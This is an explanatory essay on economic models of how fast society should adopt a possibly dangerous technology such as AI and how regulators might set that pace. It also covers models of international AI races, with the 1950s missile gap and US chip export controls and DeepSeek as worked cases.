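In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) built one of the first economic models of how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024.

The model economy has many sectors, such as banking, schools and farming. Each uses either an old technology or a new one, and the quality of the new one grows faster. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. If the disaster happens, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others cannot. A school system, for instance, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after teachers find that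 pupils learn less.

Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster. If μ is the believed chance that there will be one, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then each quiet year lowers the belief according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If μ is 20% and λ is 5% a year, the belief falls to about 16% after five quiet years and 8% after twenty.

A sector should adopt the new technology if its potential damage, δ, is below a threshold L, where

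(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration below |
|---|---|---|
| L | Highest damage at which a sector should adopt, per unit of the new technology's quality | Calculated |
| α | Output per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 |
| q | Natural logarithm of new quality divided by old quality, so e^(−q) is old quality divided by new | e^(−q) = 2/3, so the new technology is 1.5 times as good |
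| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 5% a year |
| gN | Growth rate of the new technology's quality | 3% a year |
| gO | Growth rate of the old technology's quality | 1% a year |
| μ | Believed chance that there will be a disaster | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there will be one | 0.05 |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology is stuck with it after a disaster | 0.5 |

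These values illustrate the formula and are not estimates for AI. They give L = 2. If the sectors' damages are spread evenly from 1 to 3, half the sectors should adopt now.

To put the same result in money, suppose the old technology produces $100 million a year in each sector and the new one produces $150 million, so a sector gains $50 million this year by adopting. In a sector where δ is 2, a disaster would cause $300 million of damage a year, twice what the new technology produces. If the sector is stuck with the new technology, it loses a net $150 million a year, and the loss grows by 3% a year. Discounted at 5%, those losses are worth 150/(0.05 − 0.03), or $7.5 billion. The sector also gives up the old technology's output, which would have grown by 1% a year and is worth 100/(0.05 − 0.01), or $2.5 billion. The chance that the disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck is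 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The expected loss is therefore 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, which equals the gain from adopting. A sector should adopt if its δ is below 2 and wait if it is higher.

### Level and growth pull in opposite directions

| Assumptions | L | Share of sectors that should adopt now |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the illustration | 2 | One half |
| Believed chance of disaster is 40% instead of 20% | 1.33 | One sixth |
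| New technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3% | 1.5 | One quarter |
| New technology is 2 times as good as the old one instead of 1.5 times | 2.75 | Seven eighths |
| New technology is 2 times as good and grows by 4% | 1.88 | 44% |

A technology should spread faster if it is better, but more slowly if it is improving faster. When growth rises from 3% to 4%, the discounted net loss of a stuck sector doubles from $7.5 billion to $15 billion, while the gain from adopting this year stays at $50 million. A sector that waits can still benefit from the growth by adopting the better version later, because in the model the technology improves whether or not the sector uses it.

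An official who underestimates a technology's present ability will hold back sectors that should adopt it, for example by thinking it is 1.5 times as good as the old one when it is twice as good. An official who underestimates its growth, say at 3% instead of 4%, will let too many sectors adopt it. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI, and tests tend to understate what existing models can do, so an official could easily make both mistakes. In this example the two mistakes nearly cancel out, and the official would approve adoption in half the sectors when the right share is 44%. Correcting only one mistake would make the policy worse. An official who learned the technology's true quality but still expected 3% growth would approve adoption in seven eighths of the sectors.

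The arithmetic describes a single moment. Over several years, faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which favours adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this effect can dominate at first, but faster growth eventually slows adoption. In their example, the two technologies start out equally good and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. In the illustration above, which has a better technology and smaller damages, every sector should adopt after little more than seven quiet years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are, and the gap between seven and sixty years is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a timetable.

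### How far to trust the growth result

The surprising result that faster growth lowers the best rate of adoption depends on damage rising with the technology's quality. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman assume fixed damage instead, and faster growth then raises the best rate. The assumption of rising damage suits a tool for writing computer attacks, which does more damage as it gets better. Fixed damage would suit a factory process that leaks the same amount of a chemical however efficient it becomes.

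The result also depends a lot on the model's assumption that a stuck sector stays stuck forever, which gives damage in the distant future a large weight. If stuck sectors instead became unstuck after twenty years on average, L would rise from 2 to about 5.2 with the illustrative values, and every sector should adopt at once. Raising growth to 4% would then lower L only to about 4.6, so every sector should still adopt at once. Before an official slows a technology on these grounds, it would be worth finding out how long the harm would last.

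The assumption that quality improves without use is doubtful for AI as well. Companies learn from their customers and use revenue from current AI models to help fund the next ones. If delaying adoption slows improvement, the delay does more harm than the paper's model assumes. The model also assumes that society is indifferent to risk. The paper acknowledges the economist Charles Jones's finding that the answer can depend heavily on how much people dislike risk, especially when extinction is possible.

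### Firms, taxes and the order of adoption

Firms in the model use the same formula but count only the damage they will bear themselves. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that firms count the square root of the true damage. With the illustrative values, a firm in the most dangerous sector would count 1.7 units of damage instead of 3. That is below the threshold of 2, so every firm would adopt immediately, although only half should.

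Firms in different sectors may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. The paper that presents the model gives the example of social media, where using AI to produce disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The sector where the technology could do society the most harm could then be the first to adopt it.

A government could correct this with a yearly tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. In the illustration, the tax on the most dangerous sector would be about $48 million a year, nearly a third of its output. To set such taxes, the government must know the potential damage in every sector. A single tax rate for the whole economy requires less information, but it cannot change the order in which firms adopt. It can work perfectly only if the sectors that would do the most harm to society are also those where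 firms expect to pay the most.

Regulators can instead ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the other sectors choose whether to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some such ban is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although most regulators use that name for a supervised trial. Combining the ban with a general tax usually works better than either measure alone.

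### What if only use reveals the harm?

In the Acemoglu–Lensman model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that many harms appear only when people use a technology. He calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning", because it resembles testing a product in a laboratory before it goes on sale.

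His model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The wider the use in the first period, the more likely society is to discover any harm before the second. If society can stop using the technology, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where μ is the believed chance that the technology is harmful and β is the weight on the second period. The last term is the value of what society learns. It keeps the technology if it is safe and drops it if it is not.

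Suppose b is 1, d is 3, β is 0.9 and the chance of harm is 40%. Adopting the technology brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But it has a 60% chance of being safe and bringing a further benefit worth 0.9, which adds 0.54 in expectation. The net expected gain is 0.34, so society should adopt it everywhere despite the expected initial loss.

The following table uses Gans's equations with the same invented values. For learning by waiting, it assumes that tests would expose half of all harmful technologies in the first period.

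| Believed chance of harm | No learning possible | Learning by use, adoption reversible | Learning by use, adoption irreversible | Learning by waiting, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in 59% of cases | Wait |
| 34% | Do not adopt | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in 48% of cases | Wait |
| 40% | Do not adopt | Adopt everywhere | Do not adopt | Wait |
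| 50% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Wait |

When adoption is irreversible, learning by use moves optimists and pessimists closer on how much of a technology to adopt. An optimist who would have adopted it everywhere holds back in case it turns out to be harmful, while a pessimist who would narrowly have rejected it accepts some use in order to learn. Waiting is best only when time or testing will reveal the harm without wide use.

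Gans assumes that full adoption reveals everything within one period, which makes fast adoption look better than it often is. Asbestos was widely used for decades before doctors understood how many people it was killing, because the cancers take a long time to develop. Adopting a product like that quickly exposes more people to it without revealing the harm much sooner.

He also considers spending on protection, such as better cybersecurity or help for people who lose their jobs. If adoption is reversible and only use reveals the harm, this spending makes it less valuable to adopt early in order to learn, because there is less harm to discover and avoid. He also recommends supporting several AI designs at once, so that there are alternatives to switch to. Military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and civilian power stations inherited those designs even though others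 might have been safer or more efficient.

### Trial release when people disagree

A developer and a regulator may honestly disagree about how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what a regulator should do when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and nobody can observe the developers' true beliefs.

The traditional remedy is to make the developer pay for any harm after it happens. Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, for an expected liability of $100 million. A developer who thinks the chance is 1% expects to pay only $10 million, and will release the product if it should earn $50 million. Liability fails to deter the developer because it thinks harm is much less likely than the regulator does. Limited liability weakens the deterrent further, since a company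 cannot pay more than it has. Some large insurers have also tried to exclude AI from the policies they sell to companies.

If the regulator instead taxed developers in advance, charging optimists more, every developer would have a reason to claim to be worried. A tax that does not depend on developers' beliefs has to be set for the average developer, so it will be too low for some and too high for others.

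Guerreiro and colleagues show that a limited trial avoids the problem. When the risk is high, the regulator caps the number of users in the trial. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so they all go up to the cap, whatever they believe about the risk. The regulator therefore needs its own estimate of the risk but doesn't need to know the developers' estimates.

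In the paper's model, unregulated developers also run trials, but on too many people, and they release some products that they should withdraw. The paper presents Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a voluntary trial. That release is therefore consistent with the paper's model, but it does not show that companies will choose the right size of trial without a rule.

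How many people should take part in a trial depends on how quickly it reveals harm. The model assumes that the first users are the most informative, so 10,000 users might have a 10% chance of revealing a danger that a million users would reveal for certain. Rare harms don't fit this assumption. If a system seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including a victim. A small trial that goes well is therefore good evidence only about common problems.

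The approach also fails if the developer cannot take the product back, as Meta could not after the LLaMA leak. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a trial then has no value and that the regulator should permit only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

Some harms fall on the users themselves. If students rely on a chatbot without noticing that they remember less, they will pay more for it than it is worth to them. Developers then have even less reason to hold back, which widens the gap between what they do and what would be best for society.

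### Rules for a regulator who knows little

A regulator may not know what the developer is likely to learn, or how soon. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that does best in the worst case, and recommend a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far the developer can take the technology.

An example shows why a tax on each unit can fail badly. Suppose every unit of scale earns a company 1 if the technology is good and costs it 1 if the technology is bad. A company that is 51% confident the technology is good expects to gain 0.02 per unit, so it keeps expanding. Society shares these gains and losses, but it also suffers damage equal to 0.01 times the square of the scale if the technology is bad. Society still expects a small gain at a scale of 2, but it expects to lose 47 at a scale of 100.

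A tax of 0.03 a unit would stop this company. But if a quiet year raises its confidence to 52%, it expects to gain 0.04 a unit before tax, which is more than the tax, so it starts expanding again without limit. The added optimism is reasonable but too small to justify the risk to everyone else, since at a scale of 100 society would expect to lose 44. A hard limit on scale prevents this whatever the company comes to believe. Below the limit, the fee does not rise with scale, so the company keeps its full incentive to stop if it discovers a problem.

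If the company becomes almost certain that its technology is safe, and is right, the limit holds back a valuable technology. The regulator cannot identify this case by asking the company, because a company that had become only slightly more confident would give the same answer. The regulator can raise the limit when it obtains its own evidence of safety, which is a strong argument for employing technical staff.

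A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines learning by use and learning by waiting in one model. It concludes that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how far a technology can spread by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that goes more slowly than the limit does so to keep open the option of stopping, which also benefits society. Among the rules that give the same protection, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, which makes it more credible.

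Learning about a new technology's effects can require both many users and a long time. If a drug causes a side effect in one person in a thousand, and only after five years, a one-month trial of 10,000 people will miss it, and a five-year trial of ten people almost certainly will too. Adding users quickly doesn't make slow effects appear sooner, so limiting the speed of adoption can be useful even when a company has millions of willing customers.

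A regulator with good information about the likely outcomes will often do better by using it than by preparing for the worst outcome. The argument for worst-case reasoning is strongest for a new general technology, where a regulator has little reason to trust any particular forecast of what the developer will find.

### A reason to go slowly even without danger

Speed can also matter when everybody knows exactly what a technology will do. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) considers an economy that can absorb only a limited number of workers displaced by AI at a time. Instant adoption would bring all the productivity gains immediately but also put all the displaced workers out of their jobs at once.

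A slower pace is better if it saves more in adjustment costs than it gives up in productivity. Suppose that spreading adoption over several years would give up $20 billion in productivity gains but reduce the costs of unemployment and retraining by $30 billion. The slower path would then be $10 billion better. If the technology were twice as productive, the delay would cost $40 billion and instant adoption would be better. This is the reverse of the Acemoglu–Lensman result about growth, because here the harm comes from the speed of change and does not increase with the technology's quality. The people who gain are often not the people who lose their jobs, so fast adoption can be better overall and still leave many workers worse off unless the government compensates them.

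### Which technologies fit which model

Acemoglu and Lensman's disagreement with Gans depends mainly on how people find out about harm. If tests or the passage of time will reveal it, the only drawback of waiting is that the benefits come later, but if only use will reveal it, people learn nothing by waiting. In that case, how much use they can safely risk depends on whether they can stop using the technology.

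| Technology | How its harms come to light | Can people stop using it? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Mostly in tests and trials before sale | Usually | Test first, then approve, and keep watching for rare effects |
| Driverless cars | In supervised driving, with rare accidents appearing only after many miles | Yes, while other transport remains | Trials with a fleet that grows in steps |
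| Social media algorithm | Mostly when many people use it | The software can change quickly, but habits and politics may not recover | Limited release, then expansion as evidence arrives |
| AI model on a company's servers | Partly in tests and partly in use | Mostly, because the company can withdraw access | Limited release with a rising cap on users |
| AI model with downloadable weights | Partly in tests and partly in use | No | Long testing and restricted access before publication |
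| Mirror bacterium | In tests of separate parts | No, once it spreads in the wild | Do not build it while the danger is unresolved |

According to Gans, laboratories can assess products such as medicines and building materials well, but not products such as social media and education. A laboratory can measure how a chatbot answers a pupil's question, but it can't easily discover how schools will change their examinations once every pupil has a chatbot.

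Guerreiro and colleagues note that regulators already use trials in finance and for driverless cars. Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have introduced them since. Trials suit finance fairly well, because a regulator can limit how many customers buy a new product and watch what happens to them. They reveal less about dangers that arise only when a whole market uses the same product, such as many banks selling at once because their models produce the same results.

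Some of an AI model's latent abilities can be discovered only through use, but the first person to find a dangerous one may be a criminal, who has every reason to keep quiet about it. A year without a reported disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it is in models of technology adoption. Restricting early access to users who will report what they find, such as firms that look for flaws in their own software, gives the regulator more information at less risk. All these adoption models also describe a single government that can set the pace, which is harder to do when another country may go ahead.

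Whether people can stop using a technology depends partly on their own choices. A hospital can switch off scan-reading software that proves unreliable if it has kept enough staff who can read scans without it. If it has dismissed them, going back is much harder, even though the program itself is easy to uninstall. Paying for the spare staff looks wasteful as long as the software works, and the hospital bears the whole cost, while patients elsewhere share the benefit of a health system that can stop using the software.

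## How does misjudging a rival's technology feed a race?

A government that adopts a technology cautiously cannot make a rival country do the same, so it may hurry for fear of falling behind. Hurrying creates an externality, because a country that skips a precaution keeps the whole advantage in speed but shares the danger with everyone else.

Suppose two countries are developing the same technology, and each could save time by skipping a safety test. Skipping it would earn a country $15 billion at the other's expense, but would also add 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each country $100 billion. A country that skips the test gains $15 billion and adds $10 billion to its own expected losses, so skipping looks worthwhile. If both skip it, the gains cancel out and each country's expected losses are $20 billion higher than if both had run the test.

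Neither country in this example is mistaken about anything. But the value of speed depends on how close the rival seems, so misjudging the rival can start such a race or make it more dangerous.

### Two teams and what they know

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

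Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

With two teams, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

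| What the teams know | Safety of the winner (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | μ/(2e) |
| Only their own ability, x | x/(1 + e) |
| Both abilities, which differ by Δ | Δ/e |

The first formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two amounts are equal when s = μ/(2e). In the third case, the leader only has to go fast enough that the other team would gain nothing by dropping its precautions to try to overtake. A large enough lead therefore allows complete safety.

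Averaging over all possible abilities gives the chance of disaster:

| Hostility e | Importance of ability μ | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Both abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing a rival's ability can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how close the teams are. Suppose e is 1, μ is 2, and the teams' abilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own ability, the leader assumes it is probably well ahead and accepts a 5% risk of disaster. If the leader knows how close the other team is, it accepts a 90% risk. Now suppose the abilities are 1.2 and 0.1. A leader that knows only its own ability accepts a 40% risk, but one that knows the size of its lead accepts none.

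Knowing the rival's ability is dangerous when two strong teams are closely matched. With e at 0.5, this knowledge raises the average risk once μ is above about 1.67, because as ability becomes more important, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than closely matched pairs do.

Teams in this model either know an ability or know that they don't know it, so none of them holds a false belief. But a false belief can be worse than ignorance. Suppose a leader with an ability of 1.9 believes its rival's is 1.8, when it is really 0.4. The leader will accept a 90% risk of disaster, although its real lead would have allowed complete safety. The fear of a German atomic bomb was a mistake of this kind.

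The opposite mistake, underestimating the rival, is less dangerous in the model. If the leader thinks the rival has a capability of 0.4 when it really has 1.8, the leader takes every precaution and scores 0.9. A rival that sees this can win with its safety just below 0.9. The leader then loses the race, but the risk of disaster is only about 10%. That lower risk would do little to reassure a government that fears its rival's victory more than an accident.

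Lower hostility always reduces the risk, and so does sharing the winner's gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose each company pledges half, to causes it values at 60% of keeping the money. With e at 1 and μ at 2, this lowers effective hostility to 0.625 and cuts the risk from 42% to 28% when both abilities are known. The promise works only if the companies believe the winner will pay, even though it may by then be extremely powerful.

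### When uncertainty helps

In the original model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is d higher than the other's, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

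Races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them, because cutting a corner is then more likely to change who wins. This decisiveness, m, also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's abilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with hostility at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. States compete less when they learn that their abilities are far apart, and learning that they are close gives them a strong reason to cut corners only if a small lead matters.

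Doubt about whether extra effort will produce results encourages caution, since a state may give up safety for nothing, but doubt about the rival's ability does more harm than good except in very decisive races. Nobody knows how to measure m for AI, so nobody can use the model to tell whether an AI race would be that decisive.

The danger is greater still if the losing side can also cause an accident, for example by testing an unfinished system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If nobody knows any side's abilities, hostility is 0.9, and both sides contribute equally to the risk, the level of safety that states choose falls by 45%.

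People in an experiment responded to their rivals roughly as expected, though the experiment did not confirm what its designers set out to test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

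Players in the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe choices about equally often, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour. But players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so, and they tended to do so when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and there was only weak statistical evidence that a lead made players more careful. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tested the urge to hurry but not the shared danger.

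### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model may want to warn people who can defend against it. But competitors can infer from the warning that the developer has built something powerful. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the danger is real but does not directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is. A rival then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up.

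In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the laboratory has reached an advanced stage, and nothing otherwise. Speeding up also lowers its payoff by 3, and by another 3 in expected accident losses once the danger is confirmed. The rival will therefore speed up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Among laboratories that find such dangers, 70% are advanced, so if all of them published, the rival would always speed up.

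But advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased, so they stay silent more often, and warnings come disproportionately from less advanced laboratories. The rival allows for this, and the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory settles at 60%. At that level, the rival has no clear preference about whether to speed up, and does so only some of the time.

A government might offer a reward to get more warnings. In the example, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the overall risk only if the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of them.

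| Reward for reporting | Dangerous findings reported | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |

When only public warnings are rewarded, a moderate reward works best. A confidential channel to defenders works much better, even though Ding assumes that it reaches fewer defenders and so prevents only two-thirds as much harm. Some advanced laboratories use the channel, which gives the rival less reason to try to catch up. Policy should therefore limit the reward for public warnings and offer the same reward for confidential ones.

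The changes in risk are tiny because dangerous findings are rare in the example and most laboratories stay silent. All the values are invented, so only the direction of the effects matters. An official could easily miss the harm from an excessive reward. As the reward rises from zero to 3.25, the published warnings remain accurate and come from the same mix of laboratories, but the rival speeds up more often.

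Some evidence suggests that developers respond to news of this kind. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI's response to Anthropic's warning is less clear. It soon expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its security tools, but the programme had existed since February. Anthropic had also published test results with its warning, so competitors did not have to infer the model's ability from the warning alone.

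### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and launched the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

In late 1959, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. According to an internal CIA history (1975), these estimates started a dispute among the agencies over the size and pace of the Soviet programme. The Air Force had previously expected hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In April 1960, a small working group contradicted the official estimate, concluding that the only operational Soviet site was the test range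 at Tyuratam.

Satellites settled most of the argument. The first successful American spy satellites, CORONA, operated from August 1960, according to the National Security Archive. By September 1961 analysts had identified Soviet launch sites for the first time. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the revised estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers.

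| Date | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961, as projected in late 1959 | 140–200 | |
| September 1961, revised estimate | 10–25 | |
| 1961, later figures | 4 | 40 |
| 1965 | 250–350 (American estimate) | More than 1,000 |

The projection for 1961 was at least 35 times too high by the later figure. The Americans were right that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs, but they wrongly inferred from this ability that it had built many. People make the opposite mistake when they judge what an AI model can do by its ordinary use. The 1961 revision did confirm the earlier figures for medium-range missiles.

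The CIA later judged the estimates fairly gently. *What was the Missile Gap?* calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that they contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blames the impression that the Soviet successes of 1957 made on officials and the public. The CIA was defending its own work, but the Soviet Union was easy to overestimate just after it had put the first satellite into orbit.

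Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a race with private information. Khrushchev hoped the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. But he never demonstrated a large force, and the Americans, believing they were behind, sped up. The case fits the theory up to 1961. But the United States had only 40 ICBMs when it discovered the mistake, and it built more than 900 others in the next four years. Fear of a Soviet lead may have started the programme, but it cannot explain why the Americans built so many missiles after they knew they were ahead. By then the programme presumably had contracts, factories and political supporters, the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

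The Soviet force also grew. A later estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, more than the Americans had once projected for mid-1961. Some of this growth may have been a response to the American missiles, but the figures alone cannot show that. The missile gap is also an imperfect test of the models, because it was mainly a contest over who had more missiles, while the models describe how much safety a country gives up to develop a technology first.

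### Chip controls and DeepSeek

Rivals can't use satellite photographs to assess an AI model's capabilities, as they could to count missile launchers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that countries are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead. Two rivals could even go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning.

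The United States has tried to secure its lead by limiting China's supply of computing power. In October 2022 it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that being a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America should keep as large a lead as possible. The first rules covered only chips that had both high computing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections, but the government banned its export there a year later.

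In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. It roughly matched OpenAI's recent model o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

Much of the alarm came from a claim that DeepSeek had built its model for $5.6 million. The figure came from the company's report on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing the 2.788 million H800 hours used to train V3 at $2 each. The report stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also could not include the further training that turned V3 into R1. Investors who took $5.6 million as the cost of developing a leading model from scratch were plainly wrong, and the report had been public for a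 month.

The officials who wrote the 2022 rules had made a different mistake by underestimating how well engineers could train a large model on chips with slower connections. Anyone who thought Chinese developers were years behind had also misjudged what those developers could already do.

The fall in cost was less surprising than it seemed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of roughly two to three in that time. Few people had expected a Chinese company to achieve the saving, but a forecaster who followed the trend would have expected some company to. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but anyone can check the trend against published prices.

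R1 did not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023, so it trained V3 partly on chips the first rules had allowed. Companies with more chips can also use more efficient methods to train still larger models. The controls may slow Chinese developers without keeping them far behind.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. The faster progress is, the larger the difference in capability that a given lag represents. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, a model seven months behind can finish tasks only about a quarter as long.

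Such estimates compare publicly available models. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders knew of it, so a comparison of released models in March 2026 would have understated the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A lagging model can also partly catch up by using more computing time on each answer, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

### Does a lead buy safety?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the term "AGI Racing" for the strategy of slowing a rival while avoiding anything that would slow one's own developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

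Those who favour racing argue that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since in it a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. Safety researchers may also need very capable models to study. And if AGI would let its owner dominate every other country, a democracy has a strong reason to stop a dictatorship from getting it first.

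Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country must first gain the lead and takes risks in doing so. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a country that will not stop when a model fails them. Some dangers, such as a war to stop a rival from succeeding, would remain even if engineers could make AI do exactly what its owners wanted.

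They also doubt that a lead would last or bring domination. A rival could steal a model's weights, learn from its published answers, or sabotage the computers that run it. Slightly better AI may not be enough for military victory, in which case a country would need a lead of many generations.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute in a table of payoffs. They mean only the order of the numbers to matter.

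| Own choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 according to supporters of racing, 3 according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 2 according to supporters of racing, 1 according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |

Even with the lower payoffs, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival's choice. With these numbers, holding back is better if it lowers the chance that the rival will race by more than a third, for example from 90% to 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such influence is likely, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too.

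Mistaken beliefs about a rival's intentions are especially harmful in a technology race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If so, an American effort to get there first could lead China to start racing too. But if China is already set on racing, American restraint could give up a lead that would be hard to regain.

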